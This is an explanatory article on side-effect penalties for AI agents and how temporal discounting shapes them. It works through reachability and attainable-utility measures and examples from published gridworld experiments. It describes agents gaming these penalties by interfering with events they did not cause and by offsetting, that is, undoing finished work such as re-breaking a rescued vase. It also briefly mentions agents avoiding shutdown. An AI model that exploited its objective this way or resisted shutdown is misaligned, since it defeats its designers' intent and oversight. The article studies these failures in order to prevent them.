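# Temporal discounting problems in side-effect penalties for AI agents

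## What a side-effect penalty is and where discounting enters it

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward function that lowers the reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. AI safety researchers, who also call it an impact penalty or impact regularizer, proposed it because a designer who can describe a task can rarely list everything the agent should leave alone. At every step, the penalty compares the actual world with a reference world. The agent adds up its rewards and penalties over time and gives less weight to later ones, which is called temporal discounting. If the reference world is poorly chosen, discounting can let the agent score higher by undoing finished work, postponing a harm, or making one drastic change early.

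Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to explain what such a penalty has to achieve. In the first, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Broken vases and broken eggs are equally irreversible, but the agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer route. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer would not want, so breaking the vase is a side effect and breaking the eggs is not.

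In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. The designer could subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to foresee each case. Amodei and colleagues expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want from it. However, a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however high the reward, because broken eggs can't be restored. A penalty would allow an irreversible change when the reward is high enough.

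### Steps, rewards and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of it, including the agent's own position. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The available actions usually include the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step; Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. An episode is a single run, which ends when the environment enters a terminal state, where the agent can get no more reward.

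What the agent maximises is its return, the sum of all rewards still to come, each shrunk according to its distance in time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a final reward of 1. That reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The discount factor also keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. Discounting can also be interpreted as a way to account for risk, since the agent acts as though each step had a probability of 1 − γ of the episode ending there.

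Discounting shrinks future penalties just as it shrinks future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 due in 100 steps counts for only about 0.37 today. A penalty repeated at every step forever adds up to its size divided by 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times the single penalty. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a method penalizes a change once or for as long as the change lasts.

### The general formula and the penalty weight

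At every step the agent receives

task reward − λ · d(x; b)

where x is the state it has just brought about, b is the baseline (the state of the world with which the actual state is compared), and d is the deviation measure, a rule that turns the difference between x and b into a number. The penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task; Krakovna and colleagues write β for it.

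Murphy's figures can illustrate the trade-off. If the vase stands on the 15-step route and the detour takes 17 steps, the agent gains about 0.02 in discounted reward by breaking the vase, so a discounted penalty larger than this makes the detour the better choice. A moderate penalty does not stop the agent from making an omelette, because it would lose the entire reward if it refused to break eggs.

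The formula developed over a few years. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave a powerful AI the utility U = u − μR, where u is its active goal, R is the size of its impact and μ is the weight. They wanted an upper bound on u and none on R, so that no gain in u could outweigh a large enough impact. Amodei and colleagues discussed the "impact regularizer" as one of several approaches to side effects. Krakovna and colleagues then separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure and proposed relative reachability as a measure. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised it into attainable utility preservation (AUP) and added a new baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a revised version of their paper. The idea remains in use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026)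 describes the penalty on unreachable states as a forerunner of current work on risky and irreversible actions by language-model agents, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build a supervision method for such agents on the AUP formula.

No theory supplies the right value of λ. Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that it expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that λ also has to convert units, because a deviation measure and a task reward need not share a scale. If λ is too small, the side effects remain, and if it is too large, the agent stops working. The obvious way to set λ is to start high, where the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong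 and Levinstein distrusted this procedure because a designer might lower λ a million times with the agent still doing nothing, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. In some cases, they thought, no safe range exists. Overman and Bayati's method instead raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after harmless ones. This requires that someone can recognise the harm when it occurs and that the system can tolerate a few harmful outcomes.

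### Three baselines

A short example shows how the baselines that researchers have used differ. A robot starts in a room with a dry floor, a chair by the wall and a cup on the table. In step one, the robot does nothing, and rain blows in through the window and wets the floor. In step two it moves the chair, and in step three it picks up the cup. In the actual state, the floor is now wet, the chair has moved and the cup is in the robot's gripper.

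| Baseline | World used for comparison after step three | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Dry floor, chair by the wall, cup on the table | Floor, chair, cup |
| Initial inaction baseline | Wet floor, chair by the wall, cup on the table | Chair, cup |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Wet floor, chair displaced, cup on the table | Cup |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the episode began. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses the term "future inaction baseline" for a baseline closely related to the stepwise one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future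 Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls the two inaction baselines "initial mode" and "stepwise mode".

Each of these baselines can create bad incentives. Comparison with the starting state penalizes the robot for the rain, which gives it a reason to interfere by stopping changes that would have happened without it. Under the initial inaction baseline, the chair keeps reducing the robot's reward until the robot puts it back, which can reward offsetting, or undoing its own earlier work. The stepwise baseline stops counting the chair after one step and can miss harm that appears later.

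"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein meant a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. In most later work, it means that the agent is present and always takes the no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that this is slightly different, because the mere presence of a machine can influence what happens around it. Inaction can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that, under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the no-op would crash the car and spill the coffee anyway.

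### Three deviation measures

The simplest measure that Krakovna and colleagues examine asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. It rests on a quantity called reachability. For any two states x and y,

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. A state one step away has reachability γᵣ, a state two steps away γᵣ², and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. If γᵣ = 1, distance drops out, and R is simply the best available probability of ever getting to y. The unreachability measure is then

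unreachability = 1 − R(x; b).

The measure's weakness is that it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything that makes returning to b impossible. Breaking a hundred vases then incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one. For every state y it asks how much harder y has become to reach from the actual state than it would have been from the baseline, and it takes the average:

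relative reachability = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0).

Because of the maximum with 0, only losses add to the penalty. Making a state easier to reach does not offset a loss elsewhere.

Attainable utility replaces "can the agent get to state y?" with "how well could the agent do at goal i?". The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task; Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. Let Vᵢ(x) be the best discounted return that the agent could obtain from state x if auxiliary function i were its only reward. Then

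attainable utility difference = average over all i of |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(x)|.

In AUP itself the penalty attaches to an action a in a state s, and the stepwise inaction baseline is already part of the formula:

AUP penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return for goal i if the agent takes action a now and afterwards does whatever is best for i. The division removes the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. It requires those rewards to be positive; otherwise the designer can divide by the penalty of some mild action. The absolute value counts gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue nearly any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize that. However, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) observe that it also increases the penalty for changes people would welcome.

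The two families are closely related. If each auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, and the agent can receive that reward at most once per episode, attainable utility becomes a form of relative reachability that counts gains as well as losses.

### A worked example with two vases

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) illustrate relative reachability with an environment that has two vases and four states. Both vases are whole in state 1, only the first is broken in state 2, only the second is broken in state 3, and both are broken in state 4. The agent can break vases but cannot mend them, so it can reach all four states from state 1, only states 2 and 4 from state 2, and only states 3 and 4 from state 3.

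Suppose the agent has broken a vase and is in state 2, while the baseline is state 1. We first set γᵣ = 1, so each state is either reachable or not. The agent can no longer reach states 1 and 3, both of which are reachable from the baseline. These are two of the four states, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 1/2.

If the baseline is instead state 3, perhaps because the other vase would have fallen by itself had the agent stayed idle, then state 1 is unreachable from the baseline too, and its loss no longer counts against the agent. Only state 3 is reachable from the baseline but not from the actual state, so the penalty falls to 1/4, even though the actual state is the same in both calculations.

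Discounting reachability slightly lowers the result of the comparison with state 1. Losing state 1 still contributes 1 because it was zero steps from the baseline, but losing state 3, which was one step away, contributes only γᵣ. The result is (1 + γᵣ)/4, which is 0.4975 at γᵣ = 0.99 and approaches 1/2 as γᵣ approaches 1. The comparison with state 3 stays at 1/4.

The penalty also increases with the amount of damage. With state 1 as the baseline, the undiscounted penalty is 1/2 if the agent breaks one vase and 3/4 if it breaks both, since it then loses access to three of the four states. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases. If gains counted too, the penalty for being in state 2 with state 3 as the baseline would be 1/2 instead of 1/4, because the agent can reach one state that is unreachable from the baseline.

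### The three places where a discount factor appears

The agent's own return contains the discount factor γ described above. It discounts each step's whole reward, including the penalty, according to when the step occurs. The later a given deviation occurs, the less its penalty reduces the return from the current step.

The discount factor γᵣ inside reachability, or inside the value functions of attainable utility, reduces the value of a state according to how many steps the agent would need to get there, regardless of the current time step. As a result, even reversible changes are penalized when γᵣ is below 1. Suppose that putting a displaced chair back takes three steps, and that the baseline has the chair in its old place. With γᵣ = 1, the unreachability of the baseline is 0, because the agent can still put the chair back. With γᵣ = 0.99, it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. Relative reachability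 has the same effect. In a world of just two states, each one step from the other, an agent that is in one state while the baseline is the other has a deviation of (1 − γᵣ)/2, which is 0.005 at γᵣ = 0.99 and 0 without discounting.

Either setting can be justified. Without a discount, a change that would take a thousand steps to repair counts as no change, and few designers would accept that. With γᵣ = 0.99, the same change scores almost as high as an irreversible one, but the agent is also penalized for trivial changes, including its own movement across a room. These small penalties can add up in the discounted return. If a chair is permanently displaced, and the baseline is one under which the penalty of 0.03λ recurs at every step, the total penalty with γ = 0.99 is about 3λ. With λ = 1, that is three times a task reward of 1.

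The remaining discount belongs to simulated futures. A stepwise inaction baseline looks only at the latest action, and some actions do their damage later. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the case of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building: one step afterwards the vase is still whole, and by the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is what would have happened anyway. Methods with this baseline therefore use inaction rollouts, simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues (2018), each state x receives a rollout value for each goal or target state i:

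rollout value = (1 − γ) · [Vᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x₁) + γ²Vᵢ(x₂) + …]

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow x if the agent stays idle. The weights add up to 1. It follows that damage which sets in after k steps and then remains enters the penalty at γᵏ times its full size. If the vase takes five steps to fall, that is 95 per cent at γ = 0.99; for harm that takes a hundred steps to appear, it is 37 per cent. The agent pays at the moment it acts, so in this design the delay reduces the penalty through the rollout weights and not through the return. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step instead. This is easier to compute and does not fade with delay up to that step, but any effect that shows itself only afterwards goes uncounted.

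Papers differ in how many of these discounts the designer can set separately. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) use one γ for the return and the rollouts but keep γᵣ separate, which allowed them to run the same agent with γᵣ at 0.99 and at 1. Their 2020 paper uses a single γ to discount the agent's return, to value a goal N steps away at γᴺ, and to set the probability, 1 − γ, that the current task stops and an unknown future task begins. AUP also uses one γ, 0.996 by default, for both the agent's return and the auxiliary goals, so lowering it to make the agent more short-sighted also changes the penalty. Turner and colleagues found that at low values of γ, merely moving about incurred a heavy penalty, because the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals then depended on what lay within a few steps of it.

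## Interference: stopping changes the agent did not cause

Interference, or acting to stop changes that would have happened anyway, is the main fault of the starting-state baseline. This baseline penalizes the agent for clock hands moving, people eating their lunch and rain wetting the floor as much as if the agent had caused these changes. When the agent can't prevent a change, it gets the same penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't affect its choices. But the agent can raise its return by preventing the changes that it can stop.

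Suppose that an outside event is k steps away and would add d to the deviation at every step from then on. In an endless episode, an agent that prevents the event avoids γᵏλd ÷ (1 − γ) in discounted penalties. For an event five steps away with λd = 0.1, the avoided penalty is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 9.5 at γ = 0.99. If the task reward is 1, the agent with γ = 0.99 gains far more from preventing the event than from completing its task.

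The starting-state baseline comes from work on safe exploration, in which researchers train agents to remain able to return to where they began. According to Turner and colleagues, it assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit their purposes. The baseline does no harm when only the agent changes the world, because the world would then stay in its starting state if the agent did nothing. Outside that field, researchers have mostly abandoned it. Naiff and Goel leave it out of the rest of their review because the stagnation it rewards seems undesirable. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it can penalize changes the agent did not cause. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), side-effect methods often use as their reference point a scenario in which the agent takes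 no action.

### The sushi belt and the pallet

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) built a test for interference in a gridworld, a simulated grid in which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action. When the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats the sushi. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and nothing for what happens to the sushi. One route to the goal avoids the dish, while another of the same length passes through the dish's square and pushes it off the belt.

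Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer the second route, but relative reachability with a starting-state baseline gives it one. Some states that contain the sushi were reachable at the start, and the agent can't reach any of them once the person has eaten it. Pushing the dish off the belt keeps some of those states reachable. Since the two routes take equally long, even a small penalty is enough to make the agent choose the second, and in the experiments agents with this penalty did take the sushi away.

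The unreachability measure did not produce interference here, even with the starting-state baseline. The agent can't put the dish back at the start of the belt, so the starting state is unreachable on either route and the penalty is always 1, the maximum. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld. In a world where the agent could restore the starting state by interfering, the same measure would reward it for doing so, so this result is not evidence that the measure is safe.

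Turner and colleagues used a different scene, taken from Leech and colleagues (2018). A pallet slides towards a human and stops if the agent touches it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, but a performance score hidden from the agent drops by 2 if the agent stops the pallet. The scene represents a factory in which a robot should not get in the workers' way. AUP stopped the pallet with a starting-state baseline but let it pass with either inaction baseline.

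The problem extends beyond explicit penalties. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) also expected interference from a method by Shah and colleagues (2019) that infers people's preferences from how they have arranged the starting state, and from agents that maximise empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take away a person's sandwich, because eating it removes every option that involves the sandwich.

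### A formal test for interference

Krakovna had only examples of interference until Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defined it. Their definition starts from a baseline policy, which represents what happens by default and usually takes the no-op action at every step. They reason that an agent should depart from the default only to carry out its task, so without a task, no departure should be worthwhile.

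The test therefore sets the task reward to zero and leaves only the auxiliary reward, meaning whatever the designer added to discourage side effects. For each policy π, the no-reward value is the discounted sum of what remains:

W(π) = expected value of [r_aux(s₀) + γr_aux(s₁) + γ²r_aux(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent passes through under π. An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy, starting from the first state of the episode.

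We can apply this test to the three baselines by treating a penalty as a negative auxiliary reward. Under the starting-state baseline, an idle robot loses reward at every step for the rain on the floor. If closing the window would avoid most of that loss, the robot has an interference incentive. Under the initial inaction baseline, the idle robot's world is identical to the baseline, so its penalty is zero at every step. No penalty can be lower than zero, so no policy does better than idling. The stepwise inaction baseline passes the test for the same reason. This argument assumes that the world is deterministic.

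The definition of interference depends entirely on the baseline policy, which can lead to bad outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) accept this because bad outcomes that the agent did not cause are not its side effects, and the baseline is meant to filter them out. Lindner and colleagues raise the case of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Under this definition, steering to avoid a crash counts as interference unless the task reward covers crash avoidance.

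### The two-state example

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) applied the test to their own proposal, the future-task method. They argue that side effects matter because people will want other things done later in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't afterwards put flowers in it. The method therefore pays the agent, at each step, for how well it could carry out an unknown later task:

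r_aux(s) = λ(1 − γ) · Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that goal from s, discounted at γ, so a goal N steps away has value γᴺ. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at this step; it becomes 1 in a state that ends the episode. Krakovna and colleagues gave all goal states equal probability in their experiments. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reduce to a reward for reversibility.

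The example has two states, x₀ and x₁, and the episode begins in x₀. Action a moves the world irreversibly to x₁, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always takes a. For example, x₀ could be a table with a sandwich on it, and x₁ the same table after someone has eaten the sandwich. Action a would then be standing by, and action b would be holding on to the plate.

In x₀, the agent has already reached the goal of task 0, which is worth 1, and is one step from the goal of task 1, which is worth γ. In x₁, task 1 is worth 1 and task 0 is worth nothing. The auxiliary rewards per step are therefore

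in x₀: λ(1 − γ)[F(0) + γF(1)]

in x₁: λ(1 − γ)F(1)

Both policies collect the same reward at the first step. After that, the agent that stands by is in x₁ forever and the agent that holds on is in x₀ forever. The discount weights on those later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ), which cancels the factor 1 − γ:

standing by: γλF(1)

holding on: γλ[F(0) + γF(1)]

Interference pays if the second line is larger than the first, which happens exactly when

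F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1).

The left side is what the agent gains by keeping task 0 possible. The right side is what it loses by waiting, because it starts task 1 one step late if that task comes up after all.

At γ = 0.9, the agent gains by interfering unless task 1 is at least ten times as likely as task 0. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the agent interferes whenever F(0) exceeds 1/11 (about 9 per cent). At γ = 0.99, task 1 would have to be at least a hundred times as likely, and the threshold for F(0) drops to 1/101 (just under 1 per cent). If both tasks are equally likely, the advantage of holding on over standing by is about 0.41λ at γ = 0.9 and 0.49λ at γ = 0.99.

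A more patient agent thus interferes more readily, because losing a step matters less to it while the option it saves keeps its value. Making the agent short-sighted is a poor remedy. Even at γ = 0.5, the agent gains by interfering whenever F(0) is above one third, and an agent that discounts so steeply would neglect any task that takes more than a few steps.

The inequality means the agent has an incentive to interfere, but the task reward can outweigh it. In the 2020 version of the sushi environment, the route that removes the dish is longer than the direct one, so an agent that interferes gives up some discounted task reward. The unfiltered future-task agent still interfered.

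### Filtering out tasks that would have become impossible anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) added a comparison with an imaginary reference agent. After T steps, the real agent is in some state s. The method also computes the state s′ in which the world would be if the baseline policy had run for those T steps. It then draws a future task and imagines both agents heading for its goal by the best route, one from s and the other from s′. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent N′, the task is worth

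γ^max(N, N′)

instead of γᴺ.

In the sushi example, the person has eaten the sushi in the reference world, so the reference agent never completes a task that requires it. N′ is therefore infinite and the task is worth zero, whether or not the real agent rescued the sushi. But if a vase would have stayed whole by default, the reference agent can complete tasks that involve it, and the real agent loses the value of those tasks if it has broken the vase.

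The same change reverses the result of the two-state example. The reference agent is in x₁ from the first step on, so task 0 is worth nothing whatever the agent does. Task 1 is worth 1 to an agent in x₁ and γ to an agent that stayed in x₀. Standing by now scores higher than staying in x₀ by γ(1 − γ)λF(1). If the tasks are equally likely, the difference is 0.045λ at γ = 0.9 and about 0.005λ at γ = 0.99, so a patient agent loses very little by staying in x₀.

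In deterministic environments, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline. The relative reachability penalty for a goal state is γ^N′ − γ^max(N, N′), and the agent's choices affect only the second term, so minimising the penalty is equivalent to maximising the future-task reward. Naiff and Goel write the reward as the product of a factor that measures how far the agent has fallen behind the reference agent and a weight, γ^N′. Because of this weight, losing a task that the reference agent could finish quickly reduces the reward more than losing one that would take it longer.

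### Why the filter works when nothing is random

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prove that in a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one possible outcome, no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy. The proof rests on the fact that max(N, N′) can't be smaller than N′. Since γ is below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number, so

γ^max(N, N′) ≤ γ^N′

for every task at every step. The right side is exactly what the agent would earn by following the baseline policy, because it would then be in the same state as the reference agent and N would equal N′. Multiplying both sides by the task probabilities and discount weights, none of which is negative, and adding up over all tasks and steps preserves the inequality.

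The proof uses the factor 1 − γ at every step, so it covers only episodes that never reach a terminal state. Judging by the formula, the result may not hold when the agent can end the episode. If the agent could do so just before the sushi disappeared, the factor would rise to 1 while the reference agent could still complete the sushi tasks. The agent would collect the full value of those tasks at once, whereas an idle agent would lose that value a few steps later. Ending the episode could then be worth more than doing nothing, even without any task reward.

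### Random events reopen the problem

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent whose default is to stay put in a room. A human walks in and, 10 per cent of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the human in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent. To meet both demands, the method has to compare the actual world with what would have happened on that occasion under the default.

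The method as written samples the reference world separately from the actual one. Suppose a future task is worth 1 if the vase is whole in both worlds and 0 otherwise. If the agent idles, each vase survives with probability 0.9, so both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the human, only the reference vase is at risk, so the task is worth 0.9 on average. The agent therefore gains by interfering again, by 0.09 before weighting. This difference comes from cases where the human breaks the vase in the actual world but not in the reference world.

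Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this by using the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, for both worlds. The vase then either breaks in both worlds or survives in both. An idle agent and an agent that blocks the human both earn 0.9 on average, so the agent no longer gains by blocking the human. But the physical world has no seed that a designer could copy, and Krakovna told AXRP that the proposal was "not very satisfying".

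Lindner and colleagues favour the opposite approach, comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances. They are concerned that in chaotic environments, where small causes have large effects, any single imagined history soon diverges from the actual one, whatever the agent does. In the vase example, idling leaves the chance of a broken vase at 10 per cent and incurs no penalty, while blocking the human lowers it to zero and so counts as a deviation. However, this comparison would not penalise an agent that kept the human out and then broke the vase itself one time in ten.

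AUP avoids the difficulty differently. Naiff and Goel note that its reference values are expected returns, so they are not random even in a random world. The no-op therefore always has a penalty of zero, and without a task reward no policy can do better than idling. This protection depends on the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reject because it gives an agent no reason to close a door it opened on its way out.

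## Offsetting: undoing finished work to escape a continuing penalty

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent has no reason to interfere with events that would have happened without it, because those events also happen in the comparison world. But when the agent's task is to prevent something, the comparison world contains the outcome the designer wanted to avoid, so the agent is penalized for succeeding. It can stop the penalty by letting the bad outcome happen after all. This is offsetting, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, also called "overcompensation".

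The formal test for interference does not detect the problem, because an agent without a task reward never starts the work it would later undo.

### The vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) built their test for offsetting from the sushi environment by putting a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the dish. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and nothing afterwards. The designer wants it to move the vase to safety and then stay put. Under the initial inaction baseline, a different plan scores higher:

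1. The agent pushes the vase off the belt and collects the 50.
2. In the comparison world, where the agent never moved, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks.
3. The actual world now has a whole vase and the comparison world a broken one, and the agent pays for this difference at every step.
4. The agent pushes the vase back onto the belt, where it travels to the end and breaks. The difference disappears, and the agent keeps the 50.

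In the first version of this environment, the agent could earn a further reward by putting the vase back on the belt and rescuing it again. Krakovna told AXRP that she removed this possibility with a "hack" that leaves a returned vase ahead of the agent, which can never catch up with it. Any remaining reason to put the vase back must therefore come from the penalty.

Turner and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a robot whose task is to rescue things people threw away by mistake. It might save a vase, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase. In a factory, an agent might similarly build a car and immediately take it apart.

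The starting-state baseline does not cause this behaviour, because the vase was whole when the episode began, but it fails with the sushi. The initial inaction baseline has the opposite results. The belt moves the same way in both cases, but people want different things to happen at the end of it, and neither baseline contains that information.

### What a lasting deviation costs

The incentive follows from the discounted sum of penalties. Suppose that the rescued vase adds λd to the penalty at every step. If the agent keeps it whole forever, the total cost is

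λd + γλd + γ²λd + … = λd ÷ (1 − γ).

If the vase is broken again after k steps, only the first k terms remain:

λd(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ).

With λd = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, keeping the vase safe forever costs 20, while undoing the rescue after three steps costs about 0.6. These figures are an illustration computed from the formula, not measurements from an experiment. The same calculation at other discount factors gives:

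| γ | Cost of keeping the vase whole | Cost of undoing the rescue after three steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 20.00 | 0.59 | 19.41 |
| 0.999 | 200.00 | 0.60 | 199.40 |

A patient agent has a much stronger incentive to offset, because the penalty for a permanent rescue grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the penalty for a brief one hardly changes. A short episode weakens this incentive but does not remove it. If 15 penalized steps remain after the rescue, the penalty for keeping the vase whole is 2.8 at γ = 0.99, still more than the 0.6 for a brief rescue.

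The agent collects the task reward whether or not it offsets, so raising the reward can't stop it from offsetting. Adjusting λ doesn't help either, as long as the agent loses nothing by undoing the work. With a reward of 50, γ = 0.99 and an endless episode, a permanent rescue is better than idling if λd is below 0.5. A three-step rescue is better than idling if λd is below 16.8, and better than a permanent rescue at any positive λd. The vase therefore breaks at any positive λd, either because the agent leaves it on the belt (above 16.8) or because the agent rescues it and then lets it break (below 16.8). A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent earns its reward would end up with an agent that offsets.

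Something else has to make the agent lose reward if it undoes its work. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a reward at every step while the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues explain why designers tend to leave out such rewards. A designer usually rewards a state that signals completion, such as the vase being off the belt. The designer often wants the task done because of a consequence of that state, such as the vase staying whole, but nobody can assign a reward to every consequence except in simple tasks. The omitted consequences have a reward of zero, but the penalty still applies to them.

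This matters more when a task has far-reaching benefits. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an AI that cures cancer, after which people live longer and do other things. None of this happens in the comparison world, so under the initial inaction baseline all of it can add to the deviation. Krakovna agreed that it is hard to specify every good effect of a finished task and to separate those effects from side effects.

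The incentive also does not expire. An agent that can first undo something after a thousand steps still avoids a penalty of λd ÷ (1 − γ), measured from that moment, for each deviation it can remove immediately. Naiff and Goel consider late offsetting more dangerous than early offsetting because people may have made decisions that depend on the change. They also point out that the agent need not have been under a penalty when it acted. If a designer adds the penalty after an agent has made many changes, the baseline rewards the agent for reversing as much as possible, regardless of the harm this does.

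Some offsetting is welcome, as when a robot closes a door that it opened on its way out. Even so, many researchers avoid this baseline because penalties from a single behaviour keep accumulating. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* rejects it for this reason and uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead.

### How discounted reachability gives the agent something to offset

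The calculation above assumed that a rescued vase adds to the deviation. Whether it does depends on the deviation measure and, for measures based on reachability, on the discount factor γᵣ.

An agent that has rescued the vase can still reach the states in which the vase is broken, because it can break the vase itself. Those states are only a few steps further away than in the comparison world, where the vase is already broken. This extra distance counts as a small loss of reachability when γᵣ is below 1, and as no loss when γᵣ = 1.

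A two-state model shows the size of the effect. The vase is either whole or broken, the agent needs three steps to break it, and nobody can mend it. The table gives the deviation per step, before multiplying by λ, for a rescue and for a case in which the agent breaks a vase that would have stayed whole.

| Deviation measure | Rescue, γᵣ = 0.99 | Rescue, γᵣ = 1 | Breakage, γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
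| Unreachability | 0.030 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.015 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.515 | 0.5 | 0.515 |

For relative reachability with losses only, the discounted figure for a rescue is (1 − 0.99³) ÷ 2, or about 0.015. This is much smaller than the 0.5 for breaking a vase, but it applies at every step. At γ = 0.99, the total for a permanent rescue is about 1.5λ, so a λ of about 13 is enough to produce the penalty of 0.2 per step in the earlier illustration.

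The penalty does not deter the agent from breaking the vase, even though the damage is irreversible. The vase has already broken in the baseline, so no state with a whole vase is reachable from the baseline, and the agent incurs no penalty for making those states unreachable.

With γᵣ = 1 and a penalty only for losses, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) write that there is then "nothing to offset", and in their experiments agents with this penalty left the vase off the belt. The formula suggests that this holds beyond the vase example, at least when nothing is random. Without discounting, the measure counts the states that are reachable from the baseline but that the agent can no longer reach by any route. If the agent could reach one of these states by undoing its work, the state would not have counted as lost. Undoing past work therefore can't lower the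 penalty. The agent may still gain by preventing a further loss that its earlier actions have set in motion, which is usually what the designer wants.

This protection is limited. In the two-state model, the undiscounted penalty is zero whether the vase stays whole or breaks, so the agent has no reason to break it or keep it safe. Krakovna and colleagues also conclude that penalizing reversible changes, which an undiscounted measure ignores, requires the stepwise inaction baseline.

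### Why counting gains brings the incentive back

The rescue also lets the agent reach states with a whole vase, which would be impossible in the comparison world. A measure that counts gains in reachability treats this as a deviation. Setting γᵣ to 1 no longer helps, because these states have gone from unreachable to reachable, a change that does not depend on distance. In the two-state model, the deviation for a rescue is 0.515 with discounting and 0.5 without.

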